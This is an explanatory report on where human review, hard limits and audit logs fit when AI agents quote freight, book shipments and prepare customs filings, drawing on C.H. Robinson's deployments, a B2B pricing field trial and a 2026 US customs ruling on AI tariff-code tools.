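# Human Review and Audit Logs for AI Agents in Logistics

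## What logistics agents decide, and where a person can intervene

Logistics is the business of moving and storing goods, including the pricing, bookings and paperwork involved. An AI agent in logistics is software built on a language model that uses tools such as email, rating engines (programs that calculate freight prices) and customs filing systems to carry out multi-step tasks. In human review, a person examines what an agent proposes to do or has done. A checkpoint holds a proposed action until a person approves, changes or rejects it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, proposals and actions, and of who approved those actions.

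Agents already do ordinary freight work. Johnson (2025), writing in the *Journal of Commerce*, found them in tools for booking, tracking, customs and freight-bill auditing from large and small suppliers, though most logistics staff had not yet noticed a change in how they worked. C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, announced agents for global freight in late October 2026 (*C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*, The STAT Trade Times, 2026). Some of its tasks take more than a dozen agents working together. No staff could read everything such a system sends out, so a company has to choose which actions a person should review.

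### The parties to an import

One company may fill several roles in an import. The shipper buys transport for the goods. Here, the shipper is the buyer of the goods, and its supplier abroad hands them over. A freight forwarder organizes the international journey. A carrier (a shipping line, an airline or a trucking company) moves the goods. A freight broker arranges for a trucking company to move a shipper's goods but does not carry them itself.

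A customs broker is licensed to handle customs filings for importers. The importer of record, usually the buyer, is responsible to the customs authority for the accuracy of the filing and for paying the duty. The importer keeps that responsibility even when it hires a broker, though it may have a claim against a broker who filed carelessly.

### From quote request to delivery

In a hypothetical shipment, a container of industrial pumps is going from a factory near Shanghai to a warehouse outside Chicago, and the buyer emails a forwarder for a price. *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that C.H. Robinson's agents have produced more than 80,000 ocean and air quotes for over 3,600 customers. Each quote takes two to three minutes. Previously, an air quote took a day and an ocean quote took two or three days. The agents make small, fiddly judgments. One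 agent works out which of Shanghai's two ports the buyer means, since one port is a longer haul with a toll on the way. Another checks terminals' websites and emailed notices every day for fee changes.

If the agent picks the wrong port, the forwarder either loses money because the price is too low or loses the sale because it is too high, usually without learning why. The forwarder can correct the quote until the buyer accepts it. After that, the forwarder generally has a contract and must honor the price or negotiate a release.

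The next step is booking, which reserves space on a particular sailing. The buyer's suppliers often send the booking requests, and a buyer may have 50 suppliers, which is why about ten years of digital forms automated only about 5% of C.H. Robinson's ocean and air booking requests. Agents now handle much of this work, though the company told Salivio that it still has steps to automate. The buyer may also have its own agent, in which case a mistaken booking is the buyer's own mistake. Flexport, a forwarder, lets customers connect assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT that can search rates and book at a negotiated rate without anyone opening its platform, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026).

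A person can usually cancel or change a booking before the shipping line's cut-off, sometimes for a fee. Once the ship has left, a wrong destination delays the cargo by weeks. C.H. Robinson puts the time on the water at 15 to 35 days. Carriers' terms commonly exclude or limit liability for delay, so the buyer bears most of the resulting loss unless it can show that the forwarder was at fault.

While the pumps are at sea, agents prepare the customs paperwork. At C.H. Robinson they split, sort and file more than four dozen types of document, extract the key data and look for missing items. Salivio reports a 23% cut in processing time so far, with customs brokers keeping the validation and compliance work. A misread value is easy to fix in a draft. Once the customs broker has filed the entry, the formal declaration of the goods, the importer of record is responsible for the error. US Customs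 accepts corrections for a limited period, but the importer still owes any missing duty with interest and may face a penalty. If customs holds the container, storage charges build up and are not refunded.

A freight broker finds a truck to collect the container at the port. C.H. Robinson lists freight matching, securing capacity and making appointments among the steps its agents support. The broker can withdraw an offer to a trucking company until the driver collects the container. After that, a bad choice is hard to correct, because the goods may be stolen or the truck may crash and injure a member of the public. A trucking company is normally liable for goods in its custody, up to any limit in the contract, but a fraudulent one pays nothing, so the cargo owner, its insurer and the broker have to settle who bears the loss.

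Agents also track trucks. Johnson reports that in September 2025, one C.H. Robinson agent captured 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call, and a second agent entered them in the platform that predicts arrival times. Anyone can overwrite a wrong update, but the warehouse may already have called in a crew because of it. Agents now process proof of delivery and invoices too. A person can correct a wrong invoice with a credit note but may not be able to reverse a delivery to the wrong company.

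### Checkpoints, exceptions, samples and hard limits

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a scale of human involvement. At the most cautious end, a person must approve every action of a given type. Further along, the agent needs approval at significant steps, then only at critical steps or failures, and finally not at all, though someone may audit its actions later. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

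In review by exception, people see only the cases that rules or a model flag, so the process depends on how well the flags identify errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A plausible reason is that the second system's uncertainty estimates matched its errors better. A company that compares agents on accuracy alone would miss this difference in review workload.

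In sampling, a reviewer reads a selection of the agent's completed actions. This is too late to save the shipments involved, but it helps find repeated errors and check cases that no rule flagged.

Companies can enforce hard limits without a person reviewing each action. The company sets a maximum price, a list of approved trucking companies or a spending ceiling, and software outside the agent blocks anything that breaks these limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a control layer that can allow an action, block it, alter it (such as by reducing a number to the permitted maximum) or pass it to a person. In 25 runs of a supply-chain scenario on a prototype, the testers showed every agent the descriptions of all the tools, including those outside its authority. The agents proposed 86 actions that were out of bounds, and none took effect. This was a feasibility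 test with simplified policies, and a script approved every request for human review, so it didn't measure how well people review requests. The result supports IMDA's advice to enforce limits through access controls instead of written instructions, which the model may ignore.

A limit catches only the errors its author could specify as a rule. If the agent prices the pumps from the wrong Shanghai port but the total still looks normal, the quote stays within every limit.

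### What makes a decision high-leverage

A decision is high-leverage if getting it wrong costs far more than reviewing it, because the decision is expensive, binding or hard to reverse. The easiest test is size, as long as the company measures the loss rather than the price. If the agent underprices a $900 truckload by $300, the company loses $300, whereas a wrong customs code on one shipment may be repeated on every later shipment of the same product.

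Reversibility and legal effect overlap but are different. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse when it triggers later obligations, such as entering into a contract or sale. It also treats emails to people outside the company as harder to reverse than scheduled meetings, which an agent can easily move. By that standard, every freight quote is hard to reverse. A tracking update has no legal effect but may still set off expensive work at a warehouse.

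Novelty matters because past accuracy is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases, such as a new product, a trucking company the broker has never used, or a tariff that changed last week. In their procurement example, Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest requiring human review for newly discovered suppliers when an agent's recent record shows rising risk. In the same example, routine reorders go ahead without approval, while a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director.

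Showing that an agent's error rate is low takes many checked cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) covers the statistics for software that reads invoices, bills of lading and similar papers. If a sample of *n* independent cases contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A broker that checks 100 quotes and finds them all correct can therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 2,995 clean cases, and more if many of them come from the same customer or template. The paper also proves that a system can beat another on average accuracy while doing worse on a critical item. An agent that reads addresses perfectly may still misread the country of origin, so the error rate has to be specific to the action.

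*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses tests like these to decide which actions need human review. Automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions, and a person reviews those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. If "external" is taken literally, a person would have to review nearly all freight work, since quoting, booking and filing all involve another organization. A logistics company therefore has to distinguish external messages that commit it to something from those that only provide information.

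### A three-tier scheme

IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, applied such a scheme to its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe an error would be, on reversibility and on whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent acts and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30% the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

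*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) sets similar limits for security teams in finance, but it lets the agent propose even the most serious actions, which a named person must approve and record a reason for. It also places drafting a notice to a regulator one tier below actions that bind the organization, a distinction that suits customs work well. The design is untested, and the Dayos account gives no error rates.

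The table applies the same idea to the container of pumps.

| Tier | Reversibility | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap and complete | Sorting documents; drafting a customs entry; correcting a tracking record | Agent acts within hard limits; people sample afterwards |
| 2 | Possible for a fee or before a deadline | Booking a sailing before the cut-off; offering a load to an approved trucking company | Agent acts on routine cases; a person reviews exceptions |
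| 3 | Binding, or impossible to reverse in practice | Filing an entry for a new product; handing goods to an unfamiliar trucking company; committing to a large quote | A named person approves first and records a reason |

Dayos's 60% is probably too optimistic for freight, where more of the actions reach outside the company. Sorting actions by reversibility alone would also give some of them the wrong level of review. An accepted $900 quote is as binding as an accepted $180,000 quote, so both would get the same review unless the company also considered the amount.

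### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops, and let *c* be the cost of a review, including delay. Without review the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review the company pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, at an expected cost of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule that review pays when

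*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Lonkar reaches the same result using different probabilities. If an output has probability *q* of being correct, and probability *r* of still being wrong after review, then review is worthwhile only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. Substituting *q* = 1 − *p* and *r* = *p*(1 − *d*) shows that the two inequalities are equivalent.

Two quotes with hypothetical figures illustrate when review is worth its cost. The first is a spot quote, a price for a single shipment, on a $900 truckload. The agent is wrong 3% of the time, an error costs $300, and the reviewer stops 60% of errors. Review therefore saves an average of 0.03 × $300 × 0.6 = $5.40 per quote, less than its $8 cost, which is $4 of staff time and $4 for the chance that the customer buys elsewhere while waiting. The second is a $180,000 quote for project cargo (oversized or unusually complex freight), where an error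 costs $30,000. With the same error and detection rates, review saves an average of $540, enough to cover even a specialist's review at $150.

| Detection rate | Benefit, $900 load | Benefit, $180,000 quote | Expected loss that remains on the $180,000 quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.00 | $900 | $0 |
| 60% | $5.40 | $540 | $360 |
| 30% | $2.70 | $270 | $630 |
| 10% | $0.90 | $90 | $810 |

Reviewing the small load pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least 89% of errors. A $150 review of the large quote breaks even at a detection rate of about 17%, so it can be worthwhile even if the reviewer misses most errors. But at a 30% detection rate, most of the expected loss remains, and a manager who sees a signature on every large quote could easily think the risk had gone. Detection rates well below 100% are realistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people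 overseeing a coding agent who were confident while missing silent defects.

Some small loads can still be worth reviewing, because the 3% chance of error is an average. With the other figures unchanged, review pays on any $900 load with a chance of error above 4.4%. If a flag picks out loads with a 15% chance of error, the benefit of reviewing each one rises to $27, which is the economic case for review by exception.

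Whether a person can review an agent's decision can also depend on how much delay the customer will accept. Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026) reports the chief executive's claim that an agent answers customers' quote requests in 31 seconds. A five-minute review would make those customers wait about ten times as long. An ocean customer who used to wait two or three days will hardly mind an extra hour.

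Reviewers also reject good actions. Let *f* be the share of correct actions that they wrongly reject and *G* the profit lost each time. Review then pays when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

If *f* is 2% and a wrongly rejected quote loses the job, false rejections add $1.94 to the $8 cost of reviewing the $900 load, which has $100 of profit at stake. The total of $9.94 is more than a perfect reviewer could save. For the project cargo, with $12,000 of profit at stake, false rejections add $232.80 to the $150 review and raise the break-even detection rate from 17% to about 43%. These figures are pessimistic, since many wrong rejections would only delay a quote, but a reviewer who rejects too many good quotes can still cost nearly as much as one who misses errors.

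The rule treats each action as separate, but freight actions are often linked. If an agent misreads a terminal fee by $40 and 2,000 quotes use that fee, the loss is $80,000, yet no single quote would have justified a review. The checkpoint belongs at the change to the fee table. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a related problem, in which unreviewed errors spread into later actions. Let *a* be the share of actions that go unreviewed, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action in isolation, *c* the cost of a review and *β* the strength of the spread. If reviews catch everything, the expected cost per action is (1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + *βa*). Without spread, the company should review everything when *h* exceeds *c* and nothing when it does not. With spread, the cheapest policy can lie in between. In the book's example, *h* is a third of *c* and *β*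 is assumed to be roughly 1.3, which gives *a* = 0.78, or review of about a fifth of actions. A freight company would have to estimate its own *β*, for example by tracing how often a wrong tracking update leads to a wasted warehouse shift.

Many companies have more worthwhile reviews than their reviewers have time to do. Lonkar therefore adds a cap on the share of cases that go to people, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add staff. The same work recommends planting known errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, which gives a direct estimate of *d*. How often reviewers change an agent's proposals is no substitute, because a low rate may mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. If reviewers stopped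 only 20 of 50 planted errors in project-cargo quotes, *d* would be 40%, and the $150 review above would lose about $23 per quote after accounting for false rejections. The company should then change what the reviewer sees, for instance by putting the port, the terminal fee and its source beside the price, and run the test again.

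## Freight quotes: C.H. Robinson's agents and a field trial of mixed pricing

C.H. Robinson earns the difference between what customers pay it and what it pays carriers. Based on figures in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators, it took in $16.2 billion in 2025 and kept roughly a sixth after paying for transport and the fresh produce it resells. At that rate, a $1,000 load leaves about $170 for staff, software and profit, so a quote $200 too low loses money if the customer accepts it. The company buys most of its truck space on the spot market, one load at a time, even for customers with a contract rate, so a quote is partly a forecast of what a truck will cost.

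### From an emailed request to a price

Many customers ask for prices by email, each in their own format. Microsoft's *C.H. Robinson overcomes decades-old barriers to automate the logistics industry* (2024), a case study from the supplier of the original language models, describes how the software handles these requests. It classifies the email, pieces together the shipment details, finds what is missing and carries out the steps an employee would have taken. It also works out whether the customer wants a full truck, space in a shared truck, combined truck and rail, or air freight. By November 2024 the system had sent well over half a million quotes, taking an average of 32 seconds each.

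Separate software calculates the price. According to C.H. Robinson's slide deck *LeanAI* (May 2026), the employees who manage a customer's account set a pricing strategy in advance. When a request arrives, the agent runs the company's pricing engine for one-off shipments and emails the result automatically. This makes the agent less likely to invent a price, but if it misreads the request, the engine will price the wrong shipment.

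ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) covered the global version on October 26. This version takes minutes instead of seconds and has more to look up. Salivio reports that Shanghai alone has 43 terminals with different fees. If the customer names no port, the agents suggest some based on the pickup point, how often ships sail, and whether the goods can reach the port by truck, rail or barge.

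Accounts of the time saved on truck quotes differ. Microsoft's customer remembered waits of hours, while the chief executive, Dave Bozeman, gave 15 to 30 minutes in McKinsey's *The Exchange* and up to 20 minutes at a Fortune conference. The longest figure probably includes the time an email sat unopened. Bozeman also said at the conference that employees used to answer only about 60% of requests, and that the agent answers all of them. The other 40% used to get no quote, so if human review of the agent's quotes brought back the old queue, the company would lose sales as well as pay more in wages.

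### What the company discloses about review

The pricing slide in the May deck has a step labeled "Human in the Loop", but it comes after the agent has emailed the quote. In that step, the account team gives feedback to improve later quotes. The deck doesn't show anyone approving a quote before the agent sends it. On the slide about missed pickups, by contrast, an unclear answer from the trucking company goes to a person as an exception.

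*AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, from the US manufacturers' association NAM, adds that the company's agents flag unusual cases for an employee and that human involvement tapers off as an agent improves. This describes the agents in general, so it may or may not apply to quotes. The annual report describes the pricing models as assisting employees, which fits the older way of working better than the slides' description does.

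The published average of 32 seconds per truck quote puts a rough upper limit on the share of quotes that could have waited for a person. Suppose a flagged quote takes 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, and every other quote takes no time. Then at most 32/1,200 of the quotes, or just under 3%, could have been flagged. The limit doesn't apply if the company leaves flagged quotes out of its average.

None of these accounts gives an error rate for quotes, a price above which a person must approve, or a definition of "unusual". C.H. Robinson (2026) published an analysis of results in March, but it covers the agents that enter orders and set appointments. Truckloads they handled reached the market 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7% better. These figures don't measure whether the prices were right. In *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, Bozeman (2026) argues that no shipment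 is generic and that customers' problems still require human judgment, but doesn't explain when an employee looks at a quote.

The number of capable reviewers may also be shrinking. Kahn (2026), in *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*, reports that the specialists who used to quote prices have moved to other work, such as advising on tariffs, and that the company has not had to replace the 11% to 14% of staff who leave each year. Fewer people now price freight all day, and people who do are the most likely to notice an odd price. Kahn also reports that nearly all the agents now run on the company's own models or open-source ones, so the 2024 quote figures may come from rather different software.

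### How a quote goes wrong

C.H. Robinson has not published a list of its agents' pricing mistakes, but the steps above suggest that an agent may misread the request. A customer who writes "12 pallets, Dallas to Denver" may want a whole truck or part of one, and may not mention that the goods need refrigeration. If the agent gets either detail wrong, the engine returns a reasonable price for the wrong shipment.

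Rates also go out of date. An agent that checks terminal websites once a day can be a day behind, and truck prices can change in less than a day when trucks become scarce. Every quote that uses the old rate is then wrong in the same direction.

A quote can also leave out charges. Freight companies bill separately for extras, known as accessorials, such as a truck with a lifting platform or hours spent waiting at a warehouse. C.H. Robinson lists identifying them early among the industry's persistent problems. A quote might also omit the fuel surcharge that a truckload contract usually adds to the basic rate. A missing charge always makes the price too low, so an agent that omits charges will underprice more often than it overprices, even if its other mistakes are evenly balanced.

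### Why customers accept the underpriced quotes

Equal numbers of equally large overpricing and underpricing errors don't cancel out, because customers choose which quotes to accept. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a broker sends 1,000 quotes for similar loads. The right price for each load is $1,000, and the truck costs $830. The agent gets 800 quotes right, 100 too low by $200 and 100 too high by $200. The acceptance rates in the table are hypothetical.

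| Quote | Sent | Accepted | Margin per accepted load | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (correct) | 800 | 240 (30%) | $170 | $40,800 |
| $800 (too low) | 100 | 70 (70%) | −$30 | −$2,100 |
| $1,200 (too high) | 100 | 5 (5%) | $370 | $1,850 |
| All | 1,000 | 315 | | $40,550 |

The average error across the quotes sent is zero, but the accepted quotes are $41 too low on average, and 22% of them are underpriced. If every quote had been correct, the broker would have won 300 loads and earned $51,000, so the errors cost it about a fifth of its margin.

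An underpriced quote costs the broker $72 on average, and an overpriced one costs $32.50. Of the 70 customers who accept the low price, 30 would have paid the full $1,000, so the broker gives up $200 on each. The broker loses $30 on each load from the other 40. Overpricing is easier to ignore, but it accounts for nearly a third of the losses here.

These costs are the *L* in the rule for when a review pays. With the earlier truckload figures, a review costs $8 and stops 60% of errors, so checking a quote for underpricing pays only when the chance of it is above about 19% (0.19 × $72 × 0.6 is just over $8). In this example one quote in ten is too low, so reviewing every quote would waste money. Reviewing only flagged quotes would pay only if they were about twice as likely as the average quote to be too low.

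By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who reads accepted quotes will find underpricing about twice as often as one who reads a random sample of all quotes sent. A sudden jump in the acceptance rate on one route is also a warning sign of underpricing, and it is easy to monitor.

### A field trial at a metals company

Freight companies have published no trial in which people and software share the quoting. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024) provides the closest good evidence. It studied business-to-business (B2B) pricing at a US company that buys aluminum and steel from mills, cuts it to order and sells it to machine shops and small manufacturers. The company has thousands of products and no price list. Its 17 salespeople priced each request, and customers accepted about 57% of the quotes. Customers rarely haggled; the invoice matched the original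 quote more than 99% of the time.

The trial is older than its publication date suggests, and probably took place in 2017 or 2018. Its pricing data run from January 2016 to April 2017, and *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* was a finalist for a marketing-practice prize in 2018.

The researchers built a separate linear regression for each salesperson to predict log(*m*/(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the margin, (price − cost)/price. This transformation keeps the predicted margin between 0 and 1. The inputs were facts the salesperson could see, such as the weight and cost of the metal, its market price, whether it needed cutting, and how often the client bought. Each model predicted what that salesperson would usually charge, not the best price, because it did not use data on whether clients had accepted.

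A model that copies a salesperson's pricing habits can outperform the salesperson because it applies them consistently, unaffected by mood or bonuses. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that salespeople cut their margins after a day with many sales. Late in the month, they tended to set lower prices than the models copying them until they reached their bonus target, and higher prices afterwards.

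The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 separately priced items. After a salesperson entered a price, the system randomly assigned the quote to one of two groups. For about 60% of quotes, the salesperson received an email showing the model's price beside their own. For the rest, the email showed only the salesperson's price. In both groups, the salesperson could change the price before sending the quote to the client.

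Average gross profit per item was $94.16 without the model's price and $105.11 with it, a gain of about 11%. The difference is statistically significant, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.033), and the researchers' estimate of $1.4 million a year extrapolates from only eight days at one company. Accepted items were no more profitable than before, so the extra profit came from more clients accepting, particularly where the model suggested a lower price.

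Salespeople who saw the model's price moved toward it on only 19% of items. Those who didn't see it moved in the same direction on 14%, apparently because the email made them look again. Because everyone got an email, the 11% is the value of showing a reference price, and the trial can't be used to measure the value of simply asking people to reconsider. The result is a reason to show reviewers an independent price at a freight checkpoint, although they would be checking the software's price, whereas the trial used software to check people's prices.

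### Which metal quotes were better left to people

The company would not let the models set prices on their own, so the researchers simulated the results. They estimated how likely each client was to accept a given price and applied those estimates to 11,621 later quotes. In the working paper, using the models' prices for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. A mixed policy did best, raising it by 7.8%. For each quote, a second program predicted whether the salesperson or the model would earn more, and it gave 68% of quotes to the models and the rest to salespeople.

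The 7.8% is probably optimistic, because the second program was trained on the same estimates of client behavior that were later used to score it. If those estimates are wrong for some kind of order, the program will exploit the error and the simulation will count the result as profit. The gain from using the models for everything is less exposed to this problem.

People did better on orders with very low or very high weights or costs per pound, and on quotes with several items. The researchers suggest that salespeople may know things the model doesn't, such as when they learn on the phone that an order is urgent. Another simulation used the salesperson's price only when it was far from the model's, on the theory that a large gap reflected private knowledge and a small one was noise. This raised expected profit by 6.7%.

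Columbia Business School's working paper *Robots vs. Humans* (2024) also recommends that people set prices for new customers, but the evidence for this is thinner. Its pricing models excluded clients with only one quote, and how often a client asked for quotes made no clear difference to whether people or the models priced better.

These models differed from a freight agent in three ways. An employee typed the order details into the system, so the models never had to interpret an email. The metal was usually already in the warehouse at a known cost, whereas a broker quotes before hiring a truck. A salesperson also saw every price before it went out. The study is good evidence that unusual orders deserve a person's attention, but it doesn't estimate how many misread requests a person would catch.

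### Which freight quotes to hold for a person

The table separates what companies are known to do from what seems sensible given the errors above. A lane is a route between a particular origin and destination.

| Trigger | Documented practice | Inference for freight |
|---|---|---|
| Low margin | The metals company had a minimum charge per item: $30 for high-priority clients, $150 for low-priority ones | Hold a quote that is too close to an independent estimate of the truck's cost |
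| Large order | At the metals company, a manager or preset rules often priced orders over 8,000 pounds | Hold quotes above a set dollar value |
| Unusual cargo | C.H. Robinson's agents flag unusual cases, by NAM's account | Hold oversized, hazardous or refrigerated goods, and anything the customer has not shipped before |
| Volatile lane | None found in freight quoting | Shorten the time the price is valid; hold only the largest quotes |
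| Multi-shipment bid | None found in freight quoting | A person approves the rate before it covers many loads |

The margin floor needs the most care. If the agent misses a toll, its cost estimate and its price are too low by the same amount, so the margin looks healthy. The floor works only if the cost comes from a separate source, such as what the broker paid for trucks on that lane last week. A large gap between that figure and the agent's estimate may mean that the agent misread the email, or that the email contains something the lane average doesn't reflect. A person can usually tell which by reading the email.

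Volatile truck prices alone are a poor reason to review a quote. Suppose the truck for the same $1,000 load costs $830 on average, with costs following a bell curve. If the standard deviation is $50, the broker almost never loses money, but if it is $200, the broker loses money on about one load in five, even when the agent makes no mistakes. A reviewer can't predict next week's truck prices much better than the engine can, so the detection rate would be low. Having the quote expire in an hour protects the broker and costs less than review.

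Human review is most clearly justified for multi-shipment bids. C.H. Robinson's contract rates mostly last up to a year, but the company buys most of its trucking at that day's market rate. Most of these contracts allow renegotiation and promise no particular volume, which limits the damage from a pricing error, but customers will want to send more freight on an underpriced lane. If the rate is $60 too low on a lane with 400 loads a year, the error costs $24,000. At a 3% chance of error and a 60% detection rate, a review is worth $432, enough to pay for several hours of a pricing specialist's time. A customer seeking bids for a year's freight can also wait longer than 31 seconds for an answer.

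When a request leaves out details, the customer can check the agent's guesses better than any employee could. C.H. Robinson's agents, for example, suggest ports to customers who named none and let them check the suggestion. An agent could do the same for refrigeration or a lifting platform by stating its assumptions beside the price, such as "full truck, no refrigeration, loading dock at both ends". This would add almost no time to a quote. Customers wouldn't catch stale rates, though, because they can't know what the truck will cost the broker and have little reason to complain that a price is too low.

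## Customs classification: the 2026 US ruling on AI tools

An importer who declares too low a duty rate may have to pay the government the difference years later, plus a penalty. The rate depends mostly on where the goods were made and on their tariff code, which identifies the type of goods. AI agents can suggest a code in seconds. In January 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruled on when a company needs a customs broker's license to offer that service.

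### How a tariff code works

Most countries base their codes on the Harmonized System, the World Customs Organization's catalog of goods. The first two digits of a code identify the chapter, the first four identify the heading and the first six identify the subheading. Countries that use the system share these six digits and add their own. The United States adds four. The seventh and eighth digits determine the ordinary duty rate, and the last two are used for trade statistics.

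The Snuggie, a fleece blanket with sleeves, had two plausible codes.

| Level | As a blanket | As clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 63, other finished textile articles | 61, knitted clothing |
| Heading | 6301, blankets and traveling rugs | 6114, other knitted garments |
| Subheading | 6301.40, of synthetic fibers | 6114.30, of man-made fibers |
| US rate line | 6301.40.00, 8.5% duty | 6114.30.30, 14.9% duty |

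Importers choose between headings by applying a set of legal rules in a fixed order. They start with the wording of the headings and the tariff's legal notes. If the goods still fit two headings, the importer uses the one with the more specific description. If neither is more specific, the importer classifies the product by the material or component that gives it its essential character. As a last resort, the importer uses the heading that comes later in the tariff.

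CBP treated the Snuggie as clothing. The importer sued, and in *Allstar Marketing Group v. United States* (2017) the US Court of International Trade decided that it was a blanket. The parties disagreed about what counts as a garment, not about the product's material or appearance. The court gave weight to how people used it, which was mostly to keep warm while sitting down. An agent could read every fact on the invoice correctly and still choose the wrong code, and so could a human specialist, as the court's rejection of CBP's own classification shows.

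The right code doesn't always give the right duty either, because the United States has extra duties that importers report under additional codes. These duties can change overnight. Diaz Trade Law's *Breaking Trade News* (2026) describes filing instructions that CBP published on December 3, 2026, for duties on polysilicon, a material used in solar panels, that took effect just after midnight. Importers of some products owe both a percentage duty and a second duty based on a minimum price, and must report both on each line of the entry. An agent using last week's tariff table would classify the goods correctly but leave out the new duties.

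### What CBP decided in ruling HQ H350722

Only licensed customs brokers may conduct "customs business" for others, though importers need no license to handle their own goods. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Customs Brokers* define customs business to include dealings with CBP over the classification, value and admission of goods and the duty owed on them. It also includes preparing any part of a document intended for CBP, even if the preparer neither signs nor files it.

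In HQ H350722, dated January 16, 2026, CBP applied that definition to an unnamed foreign company that ran an online platform for importers and had no license. The table is based on Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*.

| Service | Allowed without a license? | CBP's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting importers with customs brokers | Yes | The company did not help decide what the brokers needed for an entry, and did not send data to CBP |
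| Scanning shipping documents and filling in entry data | No | Preparing part of a filing is customs business |
| Suggesting tariff codes with an AI tool | Yes, if the tool stops at six digits | Eight or ten digits for goods that a broker will enter amount to directions for preparing the entry |
| Completing and submitting Form 5106, which registers an importer with CBP | No | The form is a document prepared for CBP to support an entry |

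CBP attached conditions even to the service it allowed. Finn (2026) reports in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* that the company had importers sign powers of attorney through its platform. CBP wants importers and brokers to sign these directly with each other. The platform's chat function was also a problem because the company could have read confidential client information that a broker typed into it, though importers may share their own data there. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that the company's fee may be unlawful if it depends on the entry the broker files.

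The decision on document scanning affects the most common use of AI in customs. Choosing what data belongs on an entry is customs business, whether a person or a program extracts it. According to *Even AI Needs a License* (Diaz and Pirson, 2026), the company could not have avoided the license requirement by renting another unlicensed firm's scanning tool. CBP had already decided that an unlicensed company may not extract entry data from documents and key it in, according to *CBP Further Defines Customs Business in New Ruling* (Shookman and Martel, 2023).

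Before the 2026 ruling, CBP had let unlicensed companies supply six-digit codes for the security filing that an importer makes before a ship sails, but it treated longer codes differently. Crowell & Moring's *Customs Ruling of the Week* (2022) covers the case of Hampton Products, which supplied consumer goods to large retailers. When a retailer was the importer and asked for a code, Hampton gave one for the specific goods. CBP held that this was customs business, even though Hampton was only describing its own products.

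According to Finn, a tool may be permissible under the 2026 ruling if it gives general guidance, works separately from any broker service and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Hampton's codes carried a warning that the importer should check them with an expert, but the law firm GDLSK notes that the warning did not help. The Hampton decision suggests that a disclaimer won't make a tool permissible when that tool supplies a ten-digit code for a container already on its way.

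The first six digits of a tariff code can still settle most of a classification dispute. For the Snuggie, the dispute was between 6301.40 and 6114.30. The blanket subheading, 6301.40, has only one US rate line under it, so an unlicensed tool that stopped there would in effect have chosen the 8.5% rate. CBP's six-digit cutoff limits who may prepare an entry, and a company shouldn't use it to decide which digits a person needs to check.

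### What a licensed broker may hand to an agent

Diaz and Pirson conclude from the ruling that AI "cannot replace U.S. brokers". This goes further than the decisions they describe, which were all based on the company's lack of a license. A licensed broker may scan documents and choose ten-digit codes, and the ruling does not stop the broker from using software to do so, though the broker remains responsible for the result.

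The main duty is "responsible supervision and control", which means enough supervision to ensure the firm handles customs business properly. Section 111.28 of the regulations lists 13 factors that CBP may consider. They were written with employees in mind, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Factors in section 111.28 | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Employees' training; the instructions they receive; their access to current regulations, tariffs and CBP notices | Tests before use; the agent's written instructions; a tariff table that is current on the day of filing |
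| Volume and type of business; the share of filings CBP rejects; prompt processing and payment | The same figures, kept separately for entries the agent prepared |
| Enough licensed brokers for employees to consult; supervisory visits to offices without one; audits and reviews by a licensed broker | A broker who receives doubtful codes; regular audits of the agent's entries |
| The involvement of the broker who qualifies the firm for its permit; signs that a licensed broker has a real interest in the firm's operations; communications with CBP; communications with the firm's officers or members | A named broker who sees CBP's notices about the agent's entries and can stop the agent |

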